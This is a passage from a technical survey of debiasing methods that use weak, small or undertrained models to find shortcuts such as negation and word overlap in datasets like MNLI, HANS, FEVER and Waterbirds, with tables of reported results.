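To see what TinyBERT had learned, they examined the 1,000 training examples on which it was most confidently wrong. It had predicted contradiction in 46% of them, and nearly all of those (43% of the total) had a negation in the hypothesis. It had predicted entailment in 51%, and in most of those (another 43% of the total) the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. The remaining 3% were wrong predictions of neutral. In one typical error, the premise was "Conservatives concede that some safety net may be necessary" and the hypothesis was the same claim about Democrats. TinyBERT predicted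 entailment, but the correct label is neutral.

So 86% of the errors fit two shortcuts that researchers had already found by hand. These percentages mean little unless we know how common negation and overlap are in general. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) reports that 10.4% of the MNLI hypotheses that are not contradictions contain a word from a similar list of negative words. Among TinyBERT's false predictions of contradiction, the share is about 93%, so negation was clearly driving them. The overlap count is weaker evidence, because sharing five words may be common in MNLI anyway. TinyBERT's score on HANS is more convincing. It got 99.8% of the entailed pairs right and 0.4% of the others, so it was answering "entailment" almost every time.

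Sanh and colleagues also noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" in the hypothesis often led TinyBERT to predict contradiction. They had not been looking for this pattern, so it shows how a weak model could point people to new shortcuts, but they left it for later work.

### The cheating feature

Sanh and colleagues then planted a shortcut of known strength, which they call a cheating feature. In 20,000 MNLI training examples, they put a digit in front of the hypothesis to represent one of the three labels. The digit matched the correct label with probability p and one of the two wrong labels otherwise. They trained both models on these examples and tested them on data where the digit was no longer useful.

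As p rose, TinyBERT's test accuracy fell quickly and reached 0% at p = 0.9, so by then it was relying on the digit almost completely. (This suggests that the test digits usually pointed to a wrong label, although Sanh and colleagues describe them as random. A model that followed random digits would be right a third of the time.) From p = 0.6 up, BERT-base lost accuracy faster with ordinary training than with the product of experts.

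As p approached 1, the product of experts failed too. At p = 0.9, the digit is wrong in about 2,000 examples, but at p = 0.99 it is wrong in only about 200, and the strong model has to learn the task mainly from those.

### Results on natural shortcuts

The table gives Sanh and colleagues' results on datasets with natural biases. SQuAD scores are F1, and the rest are accuracies in percent.

| Test | TinyBERT | BERT-base, ordinary training | Product of experts | Product of experts plus ordinary loss |
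|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 66.9 | 84.5 | 81.4 | 83.3 |
| HANS, entailed | 99.8 | 98.1 | 81.1 | 94.5 |
| HANS, not entailed | 0.4 | 26.7 | 56.4 | 41.4 |
| MNLI, hard part | 46.7 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 77.6 |
| SQuAD | 41.1 | 88.7 | 83.1 | 86.5 |
| SQuAD, distracting sentences chosen to fool an earlier model | 16.0 | 54.0 | 54.9 | 56.8 |
| SQuAD, distracting sentences chosen without a model | 18.6 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 61.0 |
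| FEVER | 69.4 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 85.3 |
| FEVER, symmetric | 43.1 | 55.1 | 60.0 | 57.9 |

The largest change was on the HANS pairs that are not entailed, where accuracy rose by almost 30 points. Accuracy on the entailed pairs fell by 17 points, so average accuracy on HANS rose only from 62.4% to 68.8%. The gain was also uneven. When the hypothesis was an unbroken run of words from the premise, the strong model still got only 35.7% of the non-entailed pairs right, up from 10.0%.

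Some of this change could come from the strong model predicting entailment less often in general. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that BERT with ordinary training can tell HANS entailments from non-entailments to some extent if it answers "entailment" only when it is extremely confident. After training with their debiasing method, the best threshold was the usual 0.5. If the same thing happened here, the strong model may have learned less about syntax than the 30-point gain suggests.

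The product of experts gave no improvement on the hard part of MNLI, the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. This is surprising, because negation in the hypothesis caused almost half of TinyBERT's most confident errors. Adding the ordinary loss raised the score by 0.7 points, not much more than the variation between runs, but lowered it by 0.3 points on hard examples from genres absent from the training data.

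The FEVER gain of about five points is smaller than the ten points that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got with a detector that saw only the claim. On SQuAD, the product of experts barely helped with distracting sentences and lowered the score on ordinary questions by more than five points. Sanh and colleagues suspect that TinyBERT had learned something useful about answering questions, which the strong model then avoided. Adding the ordinary loss improved all three SQuAD scores, which fits that explanation.

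They also trained BERT-base on SNLI and tested it on other NLI datasets with different biases. Using a product of experts with TinyBERT as the weak model raised accuracy by more than four points on two of them, SciTail and SPR, and changed it by less than 1.5 points on three others. It lowered accuracy by six points on the GLUE diagnostic set and by three on the hard part of SNLI.

### Small models that find forgotten examples

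Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues reached similar results without a product of experts. They trained small models on MNLI for five epochs and collected the examples that a model never learned, or learned and then got wrong again. They called these forgettable examples and expected many of them to conflict with a shortcut. They then trained BERT on the full dataset as usual, followed by three more epochs on the forgettable examples alone.

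One small model, which represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors, had 63,390 forgettable examples, about a sixth of MNLI. The two shortcuts, negative words and word overlap, no longer worked in this subset. In MNLI as a whole, 31.5% of contradictions contain a negative word, compared with 10.4% of the other examples. Among the forgettable examples, the figures were 9.9% and 11.5%. Entailed pairs normally have more word overlap than other pairs, but in this subset they had slightly less.

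| Examples used for the extra training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| 63,390 random examples | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| Forgettable for BERT itself | 83.0% | 68.9% |
| Forgettable for a small recurrent network | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| Forgettable for the word-average model | 83.1% | 70.5% |

The random examples rule out extra training alone as the explanation for the gain. Small detectors beat BERT as a detector by only about 1.5 points, so most of the gain in this case did not depend on using a smaller model. BERT had far fewer forgettable examples (17,748), but the word-average model kept its advantage when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues cut its set to the same size.

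The method also raised accuracy on PAWS from 34.5% to 48.8%, and on FEVER's symmetric test from 57.7% to 61.0%. As in the TinyBERT experiment, accuracy on the hard part of MNLI did not improve. It rose from 76.5% to 78.0% when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used a hypothesis-only network to find the forgettable examples. They conclude that general-purpose small models find the most informative shortcuts, such as word overlap, but that weaker shortcuts still require a purpose-built detector. This is a serious limitation for a method meant for unknown biases.

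### Training both models together

Clark and colleagues used a different method, mixed capacity ensembling, to keep the weak model from learning too much. The weak and strong models train at the same time and compete to fit the data. The strong model can then learn part of the task in place of the weak one, whereas a weak model trained alone will learn everything it can.

Let b(k) and p(k) again be the outputs of the weak and strong models for class k, and let π(k) be the frequency of class k in the training data. There are three predictions:

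ensemble: e(k) ∝ p(k) · b(k) · π(k)

weak model alone: l(k) ∝ b(k) · π(k)

strong model alone: h(k) ∝ p(k) · π(k)

The loss on one example is

−log e(y) − w · log l(y), with w = 0.2

The strong model's own prediction h is not part of the loss and is used only at test time. Both models can learn a shortcut, but the second term makes the loss slightly lower when the weak model learns it. The strong model has to learn complex patterns because the weak one can't represent them.

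A small example shows how strong this incentive is. Suppose there are two equally common classes and one clue that points to the correct class 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. The average loss depends on which model uses the clue:

| Use of the clue | Ensemble term | Weak model's term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model only, at 9 to 1 | 0.325 | 0.065 | 0.390 |
| Both models, at 3 to 1 each | 0.325 | 0.080 | 0.405 |
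| Strong model only, at 9 to 1 | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.464 |
| Both models, at 9 to 1 each | 0.452 | 0.065 | 0.517 |

The loss is lowest when only the weak model uses the clue, as intended. But it is only 0.015 higher when both models use the clue equally, because their odds of 3 to 1 each multiply to the correct 9 to 1. Training could easily stop there, leaving the strong model with half of the shortcut, measured in log odds.

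Clark and colleagues prevent this by requiring the two models' outputs to be independent given the label. They pass each model's output through a small linear classifier, which they fit to predict the label as well as possible from that output alone. Even if the strong model's output contains the clue only weakly, at 3 to 1, its classifier scales the clue back up to 9 to 1. The weak model's classifier does the same. The shared solution in the second row turns into the one in the last row, where the ensemble counts the clue twice and has the highest loss. Training then removes the clue from one of the models, and the loss is lower if that model is the strong one.

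This makes training a bi-level optimisation problem, which means that one optimisation problem contains another. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Both networks compute a score for each class on a batch of at least 256 examples, with every class well represented.
2. For each network separately, a solver fits the linear classifier that best predicts the labels from those scores. A penalty on large weights keeps the solution from jumping when the scores change slightly.
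3. The method combines the two classifiers' outputs with the class frequencies and computes the loss above.
4. It then computes the gradient of the loss, including the effect that a change in the scores would have on the fitted classifiers, and updates both networks.

Fitting the classifiers requires labels, so at test time the strong model uses a classifier fitted earlier on a large sample of training data. The extra work roughly doubled training time for an image model and increased it by about 30% for BERT.

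### What joint training achieved

The weak models in these experiments were not tiny. For MNLI, Clark and colleagues used a bag-of-words network that ignores word order but compares the words of the two sentences, so it can detect overlap as well as negation. For VQA-CP, the strong model was LXMERT, a network pretrained on images and captions, and the weak model used LXMERT's intermediate representations of the question and the image. On the standard version of that dataset, the weak model reached 67% by itself, not far below LXMERT's 73.4%. This weak model was hardly too small for the task, and here the method depends more on the competition between the two models.

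The MNIST experiments used three planted shortcuts that matched the digit's label 90% of the time. The first was a coloured background, and the second was a single coloured patch among randomly coloured ones. The third was a pair of colours in separate parts of the image, modelled on the two-part code words of Feng and colleagues.

Clark and colleagues also built a dataset of ImageNet photographs with six kinds of animal. Its test images have misleading backgrounds, such as a fish on dry land. To find these images, they trained a classifier on small image patches and kept the images where it classified fewer than 5% of the patches correctly.

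The table shows accuracy on data where the shortcut is absent or misleading. The last column covers strong models trained with a detector for the known shortcut.

| Test | Ordinary training | Mixed capacity ensemble | Without the independence step | Known shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, background | 67.8% | 81.2% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| MNIST, patch | 58.5% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 73.0% |
| MNIST, colour pair | 88.8% | 92.4% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
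| VQA-CP | 57.7% | 68.4% | 59.1% | 70.3% |
| MNLI, hard part | 75.6% | 77.6% | 77.2% | 79.8% |
| HANS | 61.0% | 64.4% | 64.3% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet animals | 78.4% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 87.7% |

The method beat ordinary training on every test, and on two of the MNIST shortcuts it also beat the known-shortcut detector. It improved accuracy on the hard part of MNLI by two points, where TinyBERT and the forgettable examples had produced almost no gain. In-distribution accuracy fell by only one point on MNLI and three on VQA-CP. The known-shortcut detector led to higher accuracy on the hard part of MNLI but lowered in-distribution accuracy by more than seven points. Clark and colleagues point out that a small drop may also mean the strong model still partly relies on the shortcut.

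For the VQA-CP result, Clark and colleagues also used the weak model at test time to rule out very unlikely answers. They did this to keep harmless knowledge, such as that "How many" questions have numbers as answers. Without this help, the strong model scored 66.1%, still more than eight points above its score with ordinary training.

The gain on ImageNet animals was only 1.6 points, compared with more than nine for the detector of the known shortcut. Most of the background bias evidently stayed in the strong model. The weak model was a branch from an early layer of the strong one and reached about 81% on the animal data by itself, so it may have learned a lot about animals as well as backgrounds.

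The independence step helped a lot on VQA-CP, although part of its nine-point advantage came from the choice of w. With w = 0.1, the version without the step reached 65.4%. The step made almost no difference on MNLI and HANS, and it hurt performance on ImageNet animals. Clark and colleagues explain that the network fitted the animal training images almost perfectly, which left the linear classifiers without a well-behaved solution.

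When both models were the same size, the results were poor, often worse than ordinary training, and the model in the weak role often outperformed the other on in-distribution data. Competition between the models was therefore not enough without a difference in capacity.

Choosing w required out-of-distribution development data, which people would not have for an unknown bias. Clark and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same w for every dataset, and they did no tuning on HANS. The 3.4-point gain on HANS is therefore probably the fairest estimate of how much their method helps with a language shortcut that nobody prepared for.

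Later methods keep the simple detector but use it differently. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) attaches a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer of the strong model. This network learns to predict the label from that layer's features, and further training erases those features from the layers below. The auxiliary network's size and position control how complex the erased features can be. *DBR* limits the detector's input as well as its size by giving a small network only the words most strongly associated with the labels. It reports gains on HANS and FEVER's symmetric test without losing in-distribution accuracy.

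### A small gap as a warning sign

A small network can also serve as a test of the dataset itself. If it does nearly as well as a large one on a problem that should be hard, Dagaev and colleagues take this as a warning that both may be using a shortcut. They compared ResNet-56 with softmax regression, a linear classifier, on a version of MNIST where colour predicts the digit:

| Training and test data | Linear classifier | ResNet-56 | Gap |
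|---|---|---|---|
| Both without colour | 90.8% | 99.6% | 8.8 points |
| Both with colour | 97.0% | 99.9% | 2.9 points |
| Training with colour, test without | 61.7% | 38.4% | −23.3 points |

The accuracy gap between the smaller and larger networks shrank when the shortcut was present, and the larger network lost more accuracy when the shortcut disappeared. In another experiment, each of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet had its own texture. A one-layer network scored 70.1% and a ten-layer ResNet 88.0% on the textured images, compared with 8.5% and 41.4% on the ordinary images. When trained on textured images and tested on ordinary ones, both networks scored below 1%, close to random guessing.

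Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of real and fake news articles. A linear classifier reached an F1 of 0.991, and DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, reached 0.999. All the real articles came from one news agency and the fake ones from other outlets, so a model could tell them apart by house style. Deleting a short list of words would not have removed this shortcut, because the style was spread over so many of them. Even deleting the 1,000 most predictive words lowered another linear classifier's F1 only from 0.981 to 0.926.

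When Verma tested the models on fact-checked political statements from another dataset, they ranked false statements above true ones at close to chance. Those statements average 18 words and the articles more than 400, so the change of genre may explain part of the failure. In a closer comparison, on new topics within the same collection, DistilBERT, the larger model, lost 12.9 points of average precision, a measure of ranking quality, and the linear classifier lost 5.2. The larger model was also affected more on coloured MNIST.

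A small gap between the weaker and stronger models is an easily checked warning sign of bias, but it may just mean that the task is easy. Even on ordinary MNIST, a linear classifier gets nine out of ten digits right. A large gap does not rule out bias either, since TinyBERT is almost 18 points behind BERT-base on MNLI, where both models rely on word overlap.

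## The case for an undertrained model as detector

A small network can reveal only the shortcuts it can learn, and these may not be the ones that matter for the strong model. Which patterns are easy to learn depends on a model's architecture, its pretraining and even its random starting weights. BERT, for example, had learned a lot about language before it saw any NLI data, so it may quickly pick up patterns that a word-average model cannot represent. The alternative is to use a copy of the strong model as the weak model, but give it very little data or stop its training early. Patterns that are easy for the copy to learn are also easy for the strong model, so the copy's early errors should reveal the shortcuts that the strong model would otherwise learn.

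This works only if networks learn shortcuts before they learn the task. Nam and colleagues saw this order in the training losses on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. The loss on bias-aligned examples quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on bias-conflicting examples rose at first, and began to fall only when the other loss was already close to zero. (The two losses separated in this way only when the shortcut was easier to learn than the task.)

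*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives the same pattern for a simplified two-class model. An example's margin is positive when the model classifies it correctly and starts at zero. At the start of training, the task feature raises every margin at a rate R_c. The shortcut raises the margin of bias-aligned examples at a rate R_s and lowers that of bias-conflicting examples at the same rate, so the margins change at these speeds:

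bias-aligned: R_c + R_s

bias-conflicting: R_c − R_s

If R_s is larger than R_c, the margins of the bias-conflicting examples become negative, and their loss rises above log 2, the loss from giving both labels equal probability. R_s grows with the correlation between the shortcut and the label, so bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples separate more clearly when the bias is strong.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a similar result for a two-layer network trained on data with a linear shortcut and a quadratic task feature, but adds two complications. The network may learn a little of the task while it is still learning the shortcut, so even an early checkpoint may not be a pure shortcut detector. Training can also be stopped too early, because the network's errors correspond well to the bias-conflicting examples only after a minimum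 training time.

### BERT after 2,000 examples

Utama and colleagues began by testing what BERT learns first, using the same kind of planted digit as in the TinyBERT experiments. They added a digit to 30% of the MNLI training examples, and it matched the correct label in 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of those examples. They trained BERT on the whole dataset and tested it during training on data where the digit was always correct and on data where it was always wrong. Early in training, accuracy was close to 100% when the digit was correct and close to 0% when it was wrong, most clearly at the higher match rates.

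A BERT checkpoint from this early stage has a practical defect, which is that it is unsure of everything. Utama and colleagues fixed this by training on fewer examples for more epochs:

| Training of the weak model | Ordinary test data | Digit always correct | Digit always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples, 1 epoch | 40% | 93% | 5% |
| 2,000 examples, 3 epochs | 61% | 98% | 8% |

Both models relied on the digit, but the first usually gave its chosen label a probability of only about 0.4. Under example reweighting, an example predicted correctly with probability 0.4 keeps 60% of its weight, so the strong model would train almost as usual. The second model was far more confident. Its overconfidence, which came from repeating a few examples and would normally be a fault, is useful here because it makes the weights differ between examples.

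For the main experiments, Utama and colleagues made the weak model by training BERT on 2,000 random MNLI examples, about half a percent of the dataset, for three epochs. For the easier Quora pairs, 500 examples and four epochs were enough. They chose these numbers using only the training data, looking for a confident model with 60% to 70% accuracy. The weak model then classified the rest of the training set. It had never seen those examples, so it could not have memorised the bias-conflicting ones.

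They combined this weak model with example reweighting, the product of experts and confidence regularisation. A general-purpose detector finds several shortcuts at once and so reduces the weight of many examples, which can leave the strong model short of data. To limit this, they added an annealing schedule that gradually weakens the detector's influence. At step t of T, the weak model's probabilities become

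b(k)^α / Σⱼ b(j)^α, with α = 1 − t(1 − a)/T

The exponent α starts at 1 and ends at a, which they set to 0.8. If the weak model predicts (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and class 1 is correct, the annealed probability of class 1 drops from 0.90 to 0.83 by the end of training, and the example's weight under reweighting rises from 0.10 to 0.17. With a = 0, the weak model's prediction would end up uniform and all examples would have equal weight.

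The table compares the undertrained detector with detectors for a known shortcut. That shortcut is word overlap for MNLI and Quora, and the claim for FEVER. The PAWS column gives F1 on pairs that are not paraphrases, and the other columns give accuracy in percent.

| Method | Detector | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER, symmetric | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 84.5 | 61.5 | 85.6 | 63.1 | 17.6 |
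| Reweighting | known shortcut | 83.5 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 66.5 | 51.2 |
| Reweighting | undertrained BERT | 81.4 | 68.6 | 87.2 | 65.6 | 69.9 |
| Reweighting, annealed | undertrained BERT | 82.3 | 69.7 | 87.1 | 65.5 | 61.8 |
| Product of experts | known shortcut | 82.9 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Product of experts | undertrained BERT | 80.7 | 68.5 | 85.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| Product of experts, annealed | undertrained BERT | 81.9 | 66.8 | 85.9 | 65.8 | 59.8 |
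| Confidence regularisation | known shortcut | 84.5 | 69.1 | 86.4 | 66.2 | 30.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | undertrained BERT | 83.9 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 66.1 | 33.1 |
| Confidence regularisation, annealed | undertrained BERT | 84.3 | 67.1 | 87.6 | 66.0 | 28.7 |

The best evidence for the approach is that, on HANS, the undertrained BERT was about as useful as a detector built specifically for that test. However, the known-shortcut figures for MNLI and FEVER come from earlier papers, whose models did not all have the same baseline scores. The reweighting result of 69.2% on HANS came from a BERT that scored 62.4% with ordinary training, so using the known shortcut added 6.8 points, compared with 7.1 for the undertrained detector. The difference in baselines matters more on FEVER, where the product-of-experts model with a claim-only detector rose from 56.5% to 66.2%, almost ten points, while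 the undertrained detector added about two. The near tie on FEVER's symmetric test may therefore make the undertrained detector look better than it is.

The results are also similar to those with a small detector. Using TinyBERT as the detector and a product of experts, Sanh and colleagues got 81.4% on MNLI and an average of 68.8% on HANS. With the undertrained BERT as the detector, the scores were 80.7% and 68.5%. Whether size or data limits the weak model seems to make little difference, at least for word overlap.

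In-distribution accuracy sometimes fell sharply. On the ordinary Quora test, reweighting lowered F1 for paraphrases from 87.9 to 75.7, compared with 85.5 for the known-shortcut detector. F1 for paraphrases also fell on PAWS, from 48.7 to 43.7, so part of the large gain on non-paraphrases may come from a model that predicts "not a paraphrase" more often. Annealing recovered some of the lost accuracy on MNLI and Quora but usually gave up part of the gain on HANS or PAWS. When Utama and colleagues lowered the final exponent a below 0.6, the PAWS scores dropped further, and at a = 0 they were back to those of ordinary training. The strong model can therefore still learn the shortcut at the end of training if the detector no longer affects training.

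With only 2,000 examples, the choice of examples could matter a lot. Utama and colleagues therefore trained ten weak models on different random samples of MNLI and tested each on examples that a simple detector for one shortcut gets right (easy) or wrong (hard):

| Test examples | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Split by a word-overlap detector | 79–85% | 56–59% |
| Split by a hypothesis-only detector | 72–77% | 48–50% |

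The gap was large and consistent, so the weak models reliably learned both shortcuts. One run learned nothing and guessed at random, but such a failure is easy to notice and the run is easy to repeat. The scores on the hard examples are less reassuring because they were above 33%, the score expected from guessing. A model that used only the shortcut should do no better than that on examples where the shortcut is wrong, so BERT had evidently learned something else from its 2,000 examples, either other shortcuts or part of the task. The models trained with this detector also did slightly better than ordinary BERT on four other NLI datasets, so the detector had probably not removed too much of the task.

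### Amplifying what a network learns first

Instead of stopping the weak model early, *Learning from Failure* keeps training it on the full dataset and changes its loss so that it never gets past the shortcut. Nam and colleagues used the generalised cross-entropy loss, which other researchers had developed for data with wrong labels. If p(y) is the model's probability for the correct label, the loss is

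(1 − p(y)^q) / q, with 0 < q ≤ 1

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes the ordinary loss −log p(y). The gradient of the new loss is −p(y)^(q−1) times the gradient of p(y), and the gradient of the ordinary loss is −1/p(y) times the gradient of p(y). The new gradient is therefore the ordinary gradient multiplied by p(y)^q, which is close to 1 for examples the model confidently gets right and close to 0 for examples it confidently gets wrong.

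The next table shows how q = 0.7 changes the size of the gradient on the correct class's logit, which is 1 − p(y) in ordinary training.

| Probability of the correct label | Ordinary loss | Generalised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In ordinary training, an example whose correct class gets a probability of 0.05 has almost ten times the influence of one at 0.90, which is how a network eventually learns the exceptions to a shortcut. With the generalised loss, both have about the same influence. Bias-aligned examples may outnumber the others by a hundred to one, so together they now determine what the network learns. The process also reinforces itself, because examples that the shortcut classifies correctly gain influence relative to the rest.

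The strong model trains at the same time, on the same batches, and each example's loss has the weight

W = L_weak / (L_weak + L_strong)

where L_weak and L_strong are the two models' ordinary losses on that example. Suppose the strong model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If the weak model gives it 0.99, its loss is 0.01 and W is 0.01. If the weak model gives it 0.01, its loss is 4.61 and W is 0.87. Example reweighting as in the earlier sections depends only on the weak model, whereas this weight measures how hard an example is for the weak model relative to the strong one.

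Nam and colleagues varied the share of bias-aligned training examples and measured accuracy on test data without the correlation. Group DRO, by Sagawa and colleagues, uses group labels to minimise the loss of the worst group.

| Bias-aligned | Colored MNIST: ordinary | Learning from Failure | Group DRO | Corrupted CIFAR-10: ordinary | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
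| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% | 45.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% | 30.2% | 49.4% | 40.2% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% | 22.7% | 41.4% | 32.1% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% | 17.9% | 31.7% | 29.3% |

Even when only one training example in 200 conflicted with the shortcut, the method nearly doubled accuracy on both datasets. It also beat group DRO, although that comparison is a little unfair because group DRO optimizes performance on the worst group rather than the average.

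Amplification was essential. When Nam and colleagues trained the weak model with the ordinary loss and 99% of the training examples were bias-aligned, the strong model scored 49.9% on Colored MNIST and 25.2% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, about the same as with ordinary training. The weak model had learned part of the task from the bias-conflicting examples, so they were no longer difficult for it. With amplification, its accuracy on those examples stayed close to random guessing.

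In CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, gender predicts hair colour. The method raised accuracy on bias-conflicting examples there from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to group DRO's 83.4%. When the label was heavy make-up, accuracy rose only from 33.8% to 45.5%. Nam and colleagues also collected photographs of six actions in their typical places, such as climbing on a rock wall, and tested on the same actions in other places, where accuracy rose from 51.9% to 63.0%.

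A later replication was less favourable. In *Signal Is Harder to Learn than Bias*, Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) generated new random versions of the two synthetic datasets for every run. When 99.5% of examples were bias-aligned, Learning from Failure still beat ordinary training, by 60.4% to 43.7% on Colored MNIST and by 30.0% to 22.3% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. But on Colored MNIST with 90% of examples bias-aligned, it scored 82.0%, nine points below ordinary training. With 80% bias-aligned, it scored 70.2%, while ordinary training scored 94.9%. The method can therefore reduce accuracy considerably when the bias is mild. This is a problem for unknown biases, because someone who has not identified a bias cannot easily tell how strong it is.

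Vandenhirtz and colleagues also point out that the published formula for W omits two steps of the actual method, which smooths each loss over time and divides it by the largest loss in the class. They replaced the formula and both steps with the weight (1 − b(y))^q, a form of the focal loss. With 99.5% bias-aligned data and the rest of their own model unchanged, this raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.6% on Colored MNIST and from 24.6% to 27.3% on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

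Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, found that even with the generalised loss, the weak model still learns some of the task from the few bias-conflicting examples in its training set. It was more accurate on unbiased test data than a weak model trained to predict the shortcut from explicit labels. They therefore try to remove the bias-conflicting examples first. They briefly train several models, five for example, from different random starts, and discard every example for which most of the models give the correct label a low probability. They then train the weak model on the remaining examples and use it to score the full dataset. Using several models helps because a shortcut such as gender consists of many visual cues, and different models can rely on different cues. One of their networks relied mainly on lips and another on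 hairstyle.

### Training twice

The simplest version uses an ordinary network and no special loss. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proceed in two stages:

1. Train a network normally for T epochs and collect every training example that it misclassifies. This is the error set E.
2. Train a new network of the same architecture from the beginning, with each example in E repeated λ times.

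The second stage minimises

λ Σ_{i in E} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Training of the first network has to stop early because a network trained for long enough fits the whole training set, leaving E empty. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 epochs worked best.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on four datasets. The shortcuts are the background in Waterbirds, gender as a clue to blond hair in CelebA, negation in MNLI, and mentions of demographic groups in CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments. Liu and colleagues tuned all methods on validation data with group labels. Worst-group accuracy is much lower when the methods are tuned without those labels.

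| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, although it used no group labels on the training data. Average accuracy fell by about four points. The improvement was smallest on MNLI, where the method closed just under half the gap.

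Liu and colleagues used the group labels afterwards to see what was in the error sets. On Waterbirds, E contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of E but 1.2% of the training set. The signal was much weaker on MNLI, where the worst group (neutral pairs with a negation) rose only from 1.0% of the training set to 2.2% of E. Most of the examples that an early BERT gets wrong on MNLI are presumably just difficult, which would explain the smaller improvement.

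The error set also contained examples that do not conflict with any shortcut. By the reported rates, roughly half of the Waterbirds error set was waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the correct class. Liu and colleagues think an early network misses many waterbirds, whatever the background, because only 23% of the training images show them. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so some of the method's success on this dataset comes from correcting class imbalance rather than detecting shortcuts.

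The individual examples in E hardly matter. When Liu and colleagues replaced each one with a random example from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Keeping E fixed does seem to matter. When they recomputed it during training from the second network's own errors, worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs but 77.1% with updates every 10. This fits the argument for a separate, deliberately weak model, because the second network's errors stop being a good guide to the shortcut as it improves.

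### Forgetting, voting and predictable success

Other researchers have taken different measurements from a network during training. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, for example, used BERT as its own detector by finding "forgettable" examples, which it forgot or never learned. In MNLI as a whole, the average word overlap (the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the pair) was 0.33 for entailed pairs and 0.22 for other pairs. Among the forgettable examples, it was 0.26 for both, so overlap was no longer a clue to the label. Forgettable examples cannot replace the full dataset, because models trained only on them did poorly.

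A single weak model can be an unreliable judge. In *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained such models on CelebA and checked how many of their errors were bias-conflicting. The share varied by up to four percentage points between random starts, and by more when they changed the learning rate. They therefore let a committee vote. For CelebA, it had 40 small classifiers, each with its own random sample of 300 images. An example's weight is

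w = 1 / (share of the committee that is correct + 0.02)

An example that every committee member gets right has a weight of about 1, one that half get right has a weight of about 2, and one that none get right has a weight of 50. The committee also learns from the strong model's predictions during training, so it stops emphasising bias-conflicting examples that the strong model already gets right.

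Worst-group accuracy for hair colour reached 85.5%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice. Some of the improvement may come from the features, because Kim and colleagues built all classifiers on a network that had learned from the images without labels and is less affected by correlations between labels and shortcuts. Ordinary training on the same features raised accuracy on bias-conflicting images from 52.5% to 66.8%, and the committee raised it to 87.2%. But ordinary training on these features reached only 38.5% in the worst group, so most of the improvement there came from the committee.

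*BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) uses an auxiliary model to predict whether the strong model will classify an example correctly. The auxiliary model receives the strong model's internal representation of the example, but not the label, and does not attempt the task itself. Orgad and Belinkov reason that if such a simple classifier can predict success or failure without knowing the task, the strong model is probably using a superficial feature. They multiply the example's loss by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the probability that the auxiliary model gave to the actual outcome, so predictable failures lose weight as well as predictable successes. The other methods instead give the most weight to the weak model's confident errors.

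The experiments used BERT on two tasks with social biases. The first was predicting occupations from biographies, where the model's errors for men and women follow the share of women in each occupation. Debiasing lowered the correlation between that share and the difference in recall between women and men from 0.81 to 0.69, but the typical size of the difference did not change (0.136 before, 0.137 after), and accuracy fell from 86.4% to 82.6%. The second was classifying the sentiment of tweets in African American and mainstream US English. There the typical difference in recall fell from 0.267 to 0.240, while Just Train Twice reduced it to 0.194 with slightly better accuracy. Predictable success is thus a usable signal, but it was not clearly better than the errors of an early checkpoint.

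### Signals from fully trained models

Methods that stop training early depend on stopping at the right time. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead looks for bias-conflicting examples after training has finished, when the loss is close to zero on all examples. By then the network classifies the bias-aligned examples with one shared rule but has had to memorise the others individually. Predictions on memorised examples should be less stable, so Kumar blurs each training image and checks whether the predicted class changes.

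| Group in Waterbirds | Images | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
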